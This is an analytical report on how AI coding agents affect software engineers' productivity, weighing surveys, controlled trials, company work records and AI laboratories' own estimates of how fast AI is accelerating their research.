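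In this survey, speed means how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value means how much the work is worth to the person, their team or their managers. The two differ when AI leads people to do things they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, without it. The academic has therefore done work that would have taken 156 hours without AI (36 + 120), and can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast.

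But the academic would never have spent three weeks on that website. If it is worth about as much as one ordinary day's work, the week produced 44 ordinary hours' worth of value instead of 40, a 10% increase. The same problem arises when an engineer has an agent build a polished dashboard that nobody looks at. The opposite can also happen, when AI makes possible a valuable project that nobody could have attempted before.

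METR asked respondents about value in three ways. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would remain without AI. The first and third questions should have nearly the same answer, but respondents' answers to them differed noticeably. People evidently find such questions difficult, even when they use the tools every day.

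In answer to a question that also covered other years, the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025 and two times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. March 2025 fell in the middle of METR's early trial, whose developers thought they were working about 1.25 times as fast (a 20% cut in time) but were actually slower. The survey's figure for that month is much closer to those developers' estimate than to their measured speed. It could still be accurate for the survey's respondents, since few of them were maintaining code they had known for five years.

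The developers in the trial believed that AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, when it had raised it to 119%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the twofold gain in the 2026 figure is overstated by the same factor, the actual gain would be about 1.3-fold. Nobody knows whether that factor applies to different people, newer tools and a question about value, so this only illustrates how large a correction could be.

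The sample is another reason for doubt. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and they may have had stronger views about AI, or used it more, than the rest. METR also recruited on X and through its staff's contacts, who answered much more often. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which probably attracted some people with no special interest in the subject.

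METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They know about the early trial, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate. METR leans weakly towards this explanation. They may also have corrected too much. Or their work may really benefit less, because it involves different tasks or gives them fewer chances to switch to tasks that AI does well.

The highest answers look doubtful. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in two or more answers. METR could find public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents did seem to value their tools, though. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. The offer was hypothetical, and METR treats the answer as weak evidence, partly because the profit from an employee getting more done usually goes to the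 employer.

### Felt and measured gains in other studies

The gap between what developers feel and what researchers measure also appears outside METR's work. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants since 2023. It found that results were often positive, but more so when researchers asked for opinions than when they measured outcomes and tested them statistically. The measured results included many more cases of no effect or a negative one.

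Thomas describes a large software company that followed 106 developers for three weeks, including a group new to Copilot and a control group without it. The number of code changes, the number of pull requests and the time spent all stayed about the same, yet 84% reported positive changes in their daily work. A modest gain could easily have gone undetected in such a short trial with so few people. The developers may also have noticed a benefit that the company didn't measure, such as finding the work less tiring.

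Wittig and colleagues could not combine the results into one average because the studies measured such different things. Across the studies, they counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study used five. Two studies of "productivity" can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other if one measures how satisfied people are and the other measures how many minutes they take.

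Engineers can still be right when they say AI makes them faster. An engineer whose agent finishes a week's work in an afternoon doesn't need a trial to know that it saved time. Ordinary days are harder to judge because nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so engineers can't see how long the other way would have taken. It is a separate question whether people who misjudge AI's effect on their own work can forecast its future.

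### What people learn when AI writes the code

Even when AI saves time, an engineer may learn less about the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

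The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of the group without AI, though reports often describe it as a score "17% lower". It was widest on questions about debugging. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

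The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant in a session of at most 35. But everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
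|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

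The people who handed over all the coding finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked about concepts, and they scored far lower. But each group had only two to seven people, so one strong programmer could greatly change its results. People also chose how to work, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn, so the table doesn't prove that others would score 86% by copying them.

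Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people away from AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of participants in the group without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25%. They switched to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings to make sure people complied. A trial without such checks would compare AI users with other AI users and tend to find no difference.

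In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write most of the program themselves. None of the students knew they would later be asked questions about the code.

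Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked. With the chatbot, students who knew more about web programming built better games. With the agent, nearly everybody did well, so a teacher or employer could not have identified the stronger programmers from the finished games alone.

In the final task, all the students had to extend their game with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the former agent users did worse. Most students preferred the agent, although they recognised that they understood their code less well.

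Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file answered 78% of questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let every edit through. But the groups had only seven and six students, and the first group already knew more about web programming. Balepur and colleagues also used an older model, GPT-4.1, and a game that takes less than an hour to write. An engineer who maintains the same program for years will have many more chances to learn how it works and will need that knowledge more often.

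### Whether other people can maintain the code

Someone else often has to change the code later, and this may take them longer if its author saved time by using AI. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Each member of a second group was then randomly assigned one of those solutions to develop further without AI.

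In the first group, developers who used AI finished in a median of 30.7% less time, though Borg and colleagues treat that figure as observational because only the second phase was a randomised trial. In that phase, a second group took over the first group's code. On this task, they took about as long with the AI-assisted code as with the rest, and the quality of their results did not differ significantly.

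Borg's trial took place in late 2024, before agents were common, so a person had usually read the AI's code and fitted it into the application before anyone else saw it. In METR's later study of code that agents had written alone, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed their tests. Engineers who review an agent's work closely may get code more like that in Borg's trial, but if they accept it unread, the next developer has to work on a program that nobody has understood.

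## What company and code records show

Software teams' work records cover far more people than any trial, and some track code until it reaches customers. These records show that engineers produce much more code once they have agents, but only part of the increase reaches finished software. In a study of 718 firms, coding activity rose by 20–30% after firms adopted agents, but the number of completed tasks did not clearly rise. Adoption was not random, so the results depend on comparisons with firms that may have differed from the start.

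### Before and after a firm adopts agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes on GitHub, tasks in the planning tool Jira and meetings in Google Calendar. Jellyfish also records when firms use Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

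The two economists use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at firms that adopted a tool with the change at firms that had not yet adopted it. Suppose one firm merges 100 pull requests a month before it buys agents and 135 a year later, while a firm without agents goes from 100 to 110. The first firm gained 35 and the second gained 10, so the economists would attribute the difference of 25 to the agents. Once the second firm buys agents too, they replace it in the comparison with firms that adopt later or not at all.

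This works only if both firms would have changed by the same amount without agents. If the first firm bought agents because it was about to launch a product, some of the 25 would have come anyway. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm's security, legal and purchasing checks take, which should have little to do with the firm's growth. That is plausible for firms that adopted a few months apart, but less so for firms that never adopted.

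| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
| Employment | No significant change | No significant change |

The data rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks from using agents. A task counts as finished when its code goes live, so the number of finished tasks is a closer measure of what a firm gets from its engineers than the number of pull requests. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that firms were finishing bigger tasks instead of more of them, based on a model they trained to predict how long each task would take an engineer.

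The estimate for total employment rules out a fall of more than 2.9% after firms adopted agents. The estimate for engineers alone is much less precise, and their number could have fallen by as much as 13.8% without the study detecting it.

These figures describe whole firms, including engineers who didn't use agents. In an earlier post, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the day a firm started using a business licence. If only half of a firm's engineers used agents, a 23% rise in its pull requests would mean a rise of about 46% among those who did. The figures for finished work also include non-users, so this doesn't explain why finished work rose less than coding. The short period covered might explain it. Agents reached the mass market in early 2025 and the data end in March 2026, so most firms had little time to reorganise around them.

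### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton think code review held back the gains from agents. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Jellyfish, describing a preliminary version of the study with 500 companies, had said that code quality did not seem to be suffering. The extra revisions are a reason to doubt that, although reviewers may also have become stricter with code they knew came from AI.

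Even without longer reviews, faster coding can only do so much. If coding is a share p of all the work and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a 100-hour job that includes 30 hours of coding. The other 70 hours are spent on tasks such as agreeing what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing.

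| | Coding | Other work | Total | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 hours | 70 hours | 100 hours | 1x |
| Coding five times faster | 6 hours | 70 hours | 76 hours | 1.32x |
| Instant coding | 0 hours | 70 hours | 70 hours | 1.43x |
| Coding five times faster, other work up by a tenth | 6 hours | 77 hours | 83 hours | 1.20x |

An agent that writes perfect code instantly would therefore save this team only 30% of its hours. If the other work grew by about 34%, to 94 hours, it would cancel out the time saved by coding five times faster.

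The same formula makes Chen and Stratton's result less surprising. If 23% more pull requests meant that coding was 1.23 times as fast, and coding was 30% of the work, firms would finish only about 6% more work, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from zero.

The other work does seem to grow. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) found that 82% of the engineers studied reported spending less time writing code, and that their focus had moved towards checking it. Vella and Blincoe call directing, evaluating and correcting AI output "supervisory engineering work". Some of this work, such as explaining a task to an agent in detail, hardly existed before.

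The wait for code review can grow much faster than the number of changes. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 50 pull requests a week and receive 40. In the simplest model of a queue, where pull requests arrive at random, each one takes half a working day on average to get through review. If the number received rises to 49 a week, about the increase that Chen and Stratton found, the average becomes a full week. Before that happened, a real team would probably spend more hours on reviews or read the code less carefully.

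*93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved* quotes larger figures from Faros AI, which also sells software for tracking engineering teams. In June 2025, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% bigger, which would give reviewers about five times as much code to read. Review time rose by 91%, while the teams completed only 21% more tasks. These teams may have differed from others in ways besides their AI use, so the comparison is weaker evidence than Chen and Stratton's.

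### What would loosen the limit

The limit holds only if people do the other 70 hours of work. Suppose reviewing and testing take 25 of those hours and agents halve that time. With coding already five times faster, the job would take 63.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.57x, more than instant coding alone could achieve. Agents already run tests and can comment on pull requests. But an agent may miss the same mistakes when it reviews code written by an agent built on the same model. Somebody also still has to decide whether the reviewing agent's approval is enough.

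Better code would also help, because reviewers would send less of it back, and so would catching mistakes automatically. Google Cloud (2025) recommends strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback, and warns that without them a larger volume of changes leads to instability. At Spotify, the number of code changes merged each month more than doubled as engineers used AI. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company responded with changes to its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases.

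Teams can also remove the bottleneck by reviewing less. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 pull requests that agents had helped to write for public projects up to August 2025. Developers accepted 6,819, of which only 1,501 (22%) had any review comments. They merged about three-quarters of the accepted pull requests without changing the agent's code. Occasional contributors were more likely than a project's main developers to merge the code without running automated checks.

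Reviews of AI code are not always slower. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests co-written with AI were merged faster than human-only ones and drew fewer comments, the opposite of what Chen and Stratton found. People may give agents easier jobs, and volunteer projects can accept risks that a company with paying customers can't. Fewer comments could mean that the code was better or that nobody read it closely.

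### From lines of code to released software

Gains can also shrink at stages other than review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from their first lines of code to released software. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which tool. Because many current "non-users" may be using AI privately, they matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier.

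The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Developers may adopt an agent just as they start a big new project, which would inflate the measured effect at the early stages. Demirer and colleagues guarded against this by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The drop in the effect from one stage to the next is harder to dismiss, because the same developers were measured at every stage.

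The economists explain the pattern with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. At zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI output and human effort, which is close to the shoes. Suppose code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally. The standard formula with that elasticity is:

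Output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If the 21% increase then passes through a second stage of the same kind, such as preparing a release, the gain falls to 9%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how a large gain in code can shrink to a small gain in output after two more stages.

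O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that in 28 million runs from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams, activity was very high on separate working copies of programs but flat or falling on the main versions. It also cites an engineering director for Claude Code, who said in June 2026 that verification, review and security had replaced coding as her team's bottlenecks.

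The surge in new apps that the engineer Mike Judge looked for in 2025 has partly arrived. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps began growing much faster from mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. The increase was milder in Google Play, and there was little change on SourceForge, an older download site. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. These marketplaces also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which many engineers spend their careers on.

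### Whether the gains last

A team's burst of activity after getting a new tool may only reflect enthusiasm. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects. The researchers identified the Cursor projects by configuration files that users can save with their code, which the comparison projects lacked.

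In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, and made 55% more commits. The increase in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither gain was statistically significant. The damage to quality lasted longer. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, rose by 30%, and its measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%.

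Complicated code takes longer to change, so the early speed may have caused some of the later slowdown. But He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have had to triple, or warnings increase fivefold, to cancel the gain completely. They think many developers also got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects that kept updating their Cursor files continued to add code faster. Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code, but complexity was still about 9% higher after accounting for the projects' size and pace.

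Half of these projects had three contributors or fewer, and the agents were early ones. Microsoft engineers who used newer agents in 2026 kept their gains for longer. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run in the terminal. It used data from engineers who never used either tool to estimate how many pull requests those who used one in the second week of January would have merged without it.

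The adopters merged 24% more than this estimate over almost four months, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The increase was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but chance could easily explain that difference. The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a terminal agent.

To check the method, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated it with a false starting date in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, which is within the margin of error of zero. The early adopters were therefore not already pulling ahead. The test can't rule out another cause in January, such as a deadline on a product that many of them worked on.

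The researchers also compared different weeks of the same engineer's work. Compared with weeks when they didn't use an agent, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on at least five. This comparison is less convincing because an engineer who spends a week in meetings or on holiday has little reason to open an agent and merges little code anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association.

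In the same kind of comparison, weeks with Copilot CLI had 25% more merged pull requests, and weeks with Claude Code had 11% more. This difference doesn't show which agent is better. The researchers suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI may have suited Microsoft's way of working better. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

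### Faster delivery, less stability

Merged code can still fail once customers use it. Google's DORA research programme studies how quickly teams deliver software (throughput) and how rarely their releases cause problems (stability). In 2024, it estimated that each 25-point increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. A year later, *DORA 2025* linked AI adoption to higher throughput, but often with lower stability (Harvey, 2025).

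Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this order didn't surprise him, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. If Harvey is right, stability should improve as teams adapt. Better models may also have helped throughput, since the agents of 2025 could do much more than the assistants of 2024.

DORA bases these results on survey answers, not release records. Its *Survey Questions* ask, for example, how much respondents have relied on AI in the last three months. According to the report, as quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), the estimates compare two similar people, one of whom uses AI more. But the heavier user may work at a company that takes more risks in general, and would then report more instability even if AI did not cause it.

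DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, followed by gains, according to DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026). The Cursor projects instead saw gains in the first two months that then disappeared. Firms have to train staff and change their procedures before an agent is much use, while someone with a small open-source project can start right away and lose interest by the second month.

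DORA's financial model assumes that the share of changes that cause a failure rises from 5% to 6%, according to a blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). The number of failures would rise more sharply, because a team would also release more changes. If releases rose from 100 to 123 a month, failures would rise from 5 to about 7.4, an increase of nearly half. The same post lists a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, while the assumed failure rate rises by only a fifth. Given this gap, neither figure is a reliable estimate of what happens at a typical firm.

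### What happens inside Claude Code sessions

Company records usually show what an agent produced but not what the engineer asked for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers both, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model classified each transcript by who made the decisions, how much the person knew about the task and whether the session succeeded. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

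Anthropic counted a success as verified only if the transcript included hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Beginners at a task reached that standard in 15% of sessions, and people with at least intermediate knowledge did so in 28–33%. The gap was smaller for at least partial success, which beginners achieved in 77% of sessions and the more knowledgeable groups in 91–92%. Knowledge of the problem mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

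The model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, which may exaggerate the link between them. Someone whose session goes well gives fewer confused instructions and so looks more expert. A verified success can also be code that maintainers would reject. In METR's study, maintainers would have refused about half of the agent-written changes that passed their tests.

The share of sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. Agents may have been making fewer mistakes, or correcting them before anyone had to start a new session. But people also used Claude Code more for writing and data analysis, which rose from about 10% to 20% of sessions. That would lower the share for debugging even if engineers fixed as many bugs as before.

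Anthropic estimated the value of each task from what similar jobs cost on a freelance marketplace. The average task's estimated value rose about 25% over the period, and building new software had the largest increase, at 43%. The prices are a model's rough estimates, though a consistent error would affect the trend less than the dollar amounts. Anthropic also can't see whether anybody used the results, so the increase doesn't show that the tool produced more value.

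Anthropic is studying its own product, using its own model as the judge, and it benefits if customers believe Claude Code is taking on more valuable work. It does publish less flattering results, such as the low rate of verified success. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person, which are a substantial share of use and probably include much of the most automated work.

### What the counts leave out

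Pull requests, commits and lines of code are easy to count, but an agent can increase all three without making the software better. An engineer who removes 500 unnecessary lines may improve a program more than one who adds 500, but only the second increases the count of lines added. The number of commits depends on how often someone saves their work, and an agent may save after every step. Developers also choose how to divide their work into pull requests, which was already a problem in the large trials of Copilot.

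Counts of merged pull requests include those that fix earlier mistakes. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests a month, five of which are fixes. With agents it merges 124, but 15 are fixes. The total rises by 24%, but the number that add something new rises by only 15%, from 95 to 109. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss this extra repair work, along with any added complexity in the code.

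Some of an engineer's most useful work doesn't appear in these records. If an engineer talks a customer out of a feature that nobody needs, the company saves weeks of work, but the count of pull requests goes down. The count can also understate the value of work that is recorded. One Microsoft engineer used an agent to split a huge set of tests into five files, a job they would never have taken on before. That may count as a single pull request, although it could save colleagues time for years.

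The counts become even less informative when people compete on them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a *Fortune* report about a dashboard that ranked Meta's employees by how many tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, they used. The top user averaged 281 billion in 30 days, which would cost over $1.4 million at the price *Fortune* used. Such a ranking gives people a reason to keep agents running whether or not the work is useful, and a target for pull requests would do much the same.

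### Who adopts first

Early adopters differ from their colleagues. At Microsoft, engineers who had created at least two pull requests per week before the rollout of Copilot CLI had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none, and 31% higher odds of continuing to use it. Senior engineers were also somewhat more likely to try it. Comparing users with non-users would therefore have overstated the agent's effect, because it would have included output that these engineers would have produced anyway.

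Colleagues mattered more than seniority for adoption. When over a quarter of the engineers in someone's wider group already used the tool, their odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher than if none did. A person with a 5% chance otherwise would have about a 14% chance. Teams may pass on good habits, or similar people may work together and become interested at the same time. Either way, adoption comes in clusters, and a team that adopts together may share a project or deadline that also affects its output.

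The studies of Microsoft, Cursor and the 718 firms all try to account for such differences by comparing each group with its own past. That removes any advantage the early adopters always had, but it can't show how much later adopters will gain. People who expect an agent to help them have the most reason to try it first, so the average gain could fall as others adopt it. It could also rise, since Demirer and colleagues found larger gains among less active developers, and at Microsoft the gains were larger for junior engineers, who had been slower to try the tool.

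## What engineers inside AI laboratories report

Engineers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build new models with the help of ones that nobody outside can use yet. If coding agents are speeding up AI development, these engineers should be among the first to notice, and many of them say it is happening. In November 2026 METR largely agreed, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information from METR's report.

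In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This was not false, but it could mislead readers about how close the estimate was to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR used the private data to calculate a figure of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators.

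The companies also have reasons both to overstate and to understate their acceleration. Rapid progress attracts investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. But its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the company said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. It may therefore prefer to report a figure just below two. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown at the same time as the company published figures on its own acceleration.

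### Anthropic's 2025 staff survey

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic (2025) reported that the respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. They thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

These averages are rough because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked respondents to choose from ranges, such as getting 40–60% more done in the same time, with a single option for anything above 100%. The 14% who chose that option could have slightly more than doubled their output or tripled it. The average gain would be about 14 points higher if they had all tripled it than if they had all only just doubled it. Respondents also gave the figures for a year earlier from memory.

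Respondents gave their names in the first question, so they could not anonymously report that their employer's product was unhelpful. Recruitment may have added to the bias. Sixty-eight people responded to posts in the company's internal chat, and another 64 responded after the researchers contacted 207 people directly. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part.

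Respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Since they used Claude for 59% of their work, that is about 16% of all their work. For someone whose output rose from 100 units to 150, this extra work would be about 24 units, roughly half the gain. Much of it was small fixes, documentation and optional tools such as dashboards. As in METR's survey of technical workers, the value of their output probably rose less than the amount.

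The company's records also show that engineers were giving Claude more freedom. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 per session to 21.2, and the engineer's messages fell from an average of 6.2 per session to 4.1. Merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when the engineering department adopted Claude Code, but Anthropic had no comparison group to show how much they would have risen anyway.

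Later estimates by Anthropic's staff were much higher.

| Date | Who answered | Estimate of their own productivity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, from memory | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.2x (average) |
| August 2025 | The same 132 | 1.5x (average) |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | About 4x (median) |
| October 2026 | Staff who voted in informal chat polls | About 12x (average) |

The March figure, which gentic.news reported, was for output with a preview of the Mythos model. The October figure was for the most capable model inside the company, and staff voted by adding emoji to a message. The table suggests that people at Anthropic felt AI was helping them much more than it had in 2025, but it doesn't show an eightfold rise in 14 months, because the questions and respondents differed.

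Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold productivity gain would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner. It asks Anthropic to define the gain precisely and say whether its leaders believe the number, and it favours having an outside organisation run such surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answers and the framing, and pointed out that people are bad at this kind of estimate.

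### How much of the code Claude writes

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers merged, on average, eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality.

News reports from that time disagree about Claude's share of the code. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline put the share above 90%. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports newer figures from the share-sale filing. According to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

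Either Claude's share was well above 90%, or those two figures measure different things. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of 45 times the old amount of code, people wrote 4.5 times the old amount by hand, which is hard to believe of engineers who mostly direct agents. For people to write no more code by hand than the total in 2024, Claude's share would have to be about 98%.

The increase from eight to 45 times within a quarter is also a reason to be cautious about the measure. If Anthropic counted code the same way both times, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months. METR estimates a doubling of the company's pace of progress over a whole year. Most of the additional code must therefore have contributed much less to progress than the code engineers wrote in 2024. Counting who wrote the lines also leaves out who decided what to build, and in Claude Code sessions people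 still made most of those decisions.

### The estimate that Claude leads 26% of the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is meant to cover all research and development, including tasks other than coding.

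IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains Anthropic's method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, chat messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate copy of Claude rated the findings on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, which seems to be what Anthropic means by "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

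No category reached AL5. Over 90% of the work was at or above the level where AI "collaborates". A program written half by an engineer and half by Claude would probably count toward that 90% but not toward the 26%.

Using Claude as both investigator and rater made it possible to cover thousands of tasks, but the two copies could share the same errors. Written records may also capture more of the agent's work than the engineer's. An agent leaves a transcript of every command, while an engineer who realises over lunch that an experiment is pointless may leave no trace. A rater who saw only the records would give the agent too much credit. Having people independently rate a sample would show how large this error is.

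The jump from 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more abrupt than it was, because the measure counts only work above a fixed level. For example, Claude might have done about half of each of four tasks in February, then 55% of three of them and 80% of the fourth in August. If "leading" a task means doing at least 75% of it, Claude would have gone from leading none of the tasks to leading a quarter of them, while its average contribution rose only from 50% to 61%. Still, the measure would hardly have moved if agents' role had stayed the same.

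Anthropic has also compared what its researchers did next at difficult points in real projects with what Claude would have done. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The Next Web describes the score as how often Claude matched the researcher's judgement, but gentic.news describes it as how often Claude's choice was better. If gentic.news is right, the models went from about equal to the researchers to clearly ahead of them at these points. Even then, choosing a good next step in someone else's project is easier than choosing a good project, and the comparison was made at difficult points, where people are most likely to go wrong.

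### What OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines the tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. But Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

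Engineers at an AI company could form very different opinions of agents depending on whether they use them to monitor training runs or to write inference code. An agent that monitors a training run reads logs and graphs and reports anything unusual. Inference code has to be fast as well as correct, often on thousands of chips at once, and a change that works in a small test may slow down the whole service.

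The wide gap in success rates between tasks also makes the overall rise harder to interpret. If researchers handed over only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if agents got no better at either. This may have happened on a smaller scale, since an earlier OpenAI report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found that monitoring runs was one of the uses that had grown most since January. That report also found higher success rates for tasks of several lengths, so better agents are the most likely reason for much of the increase.

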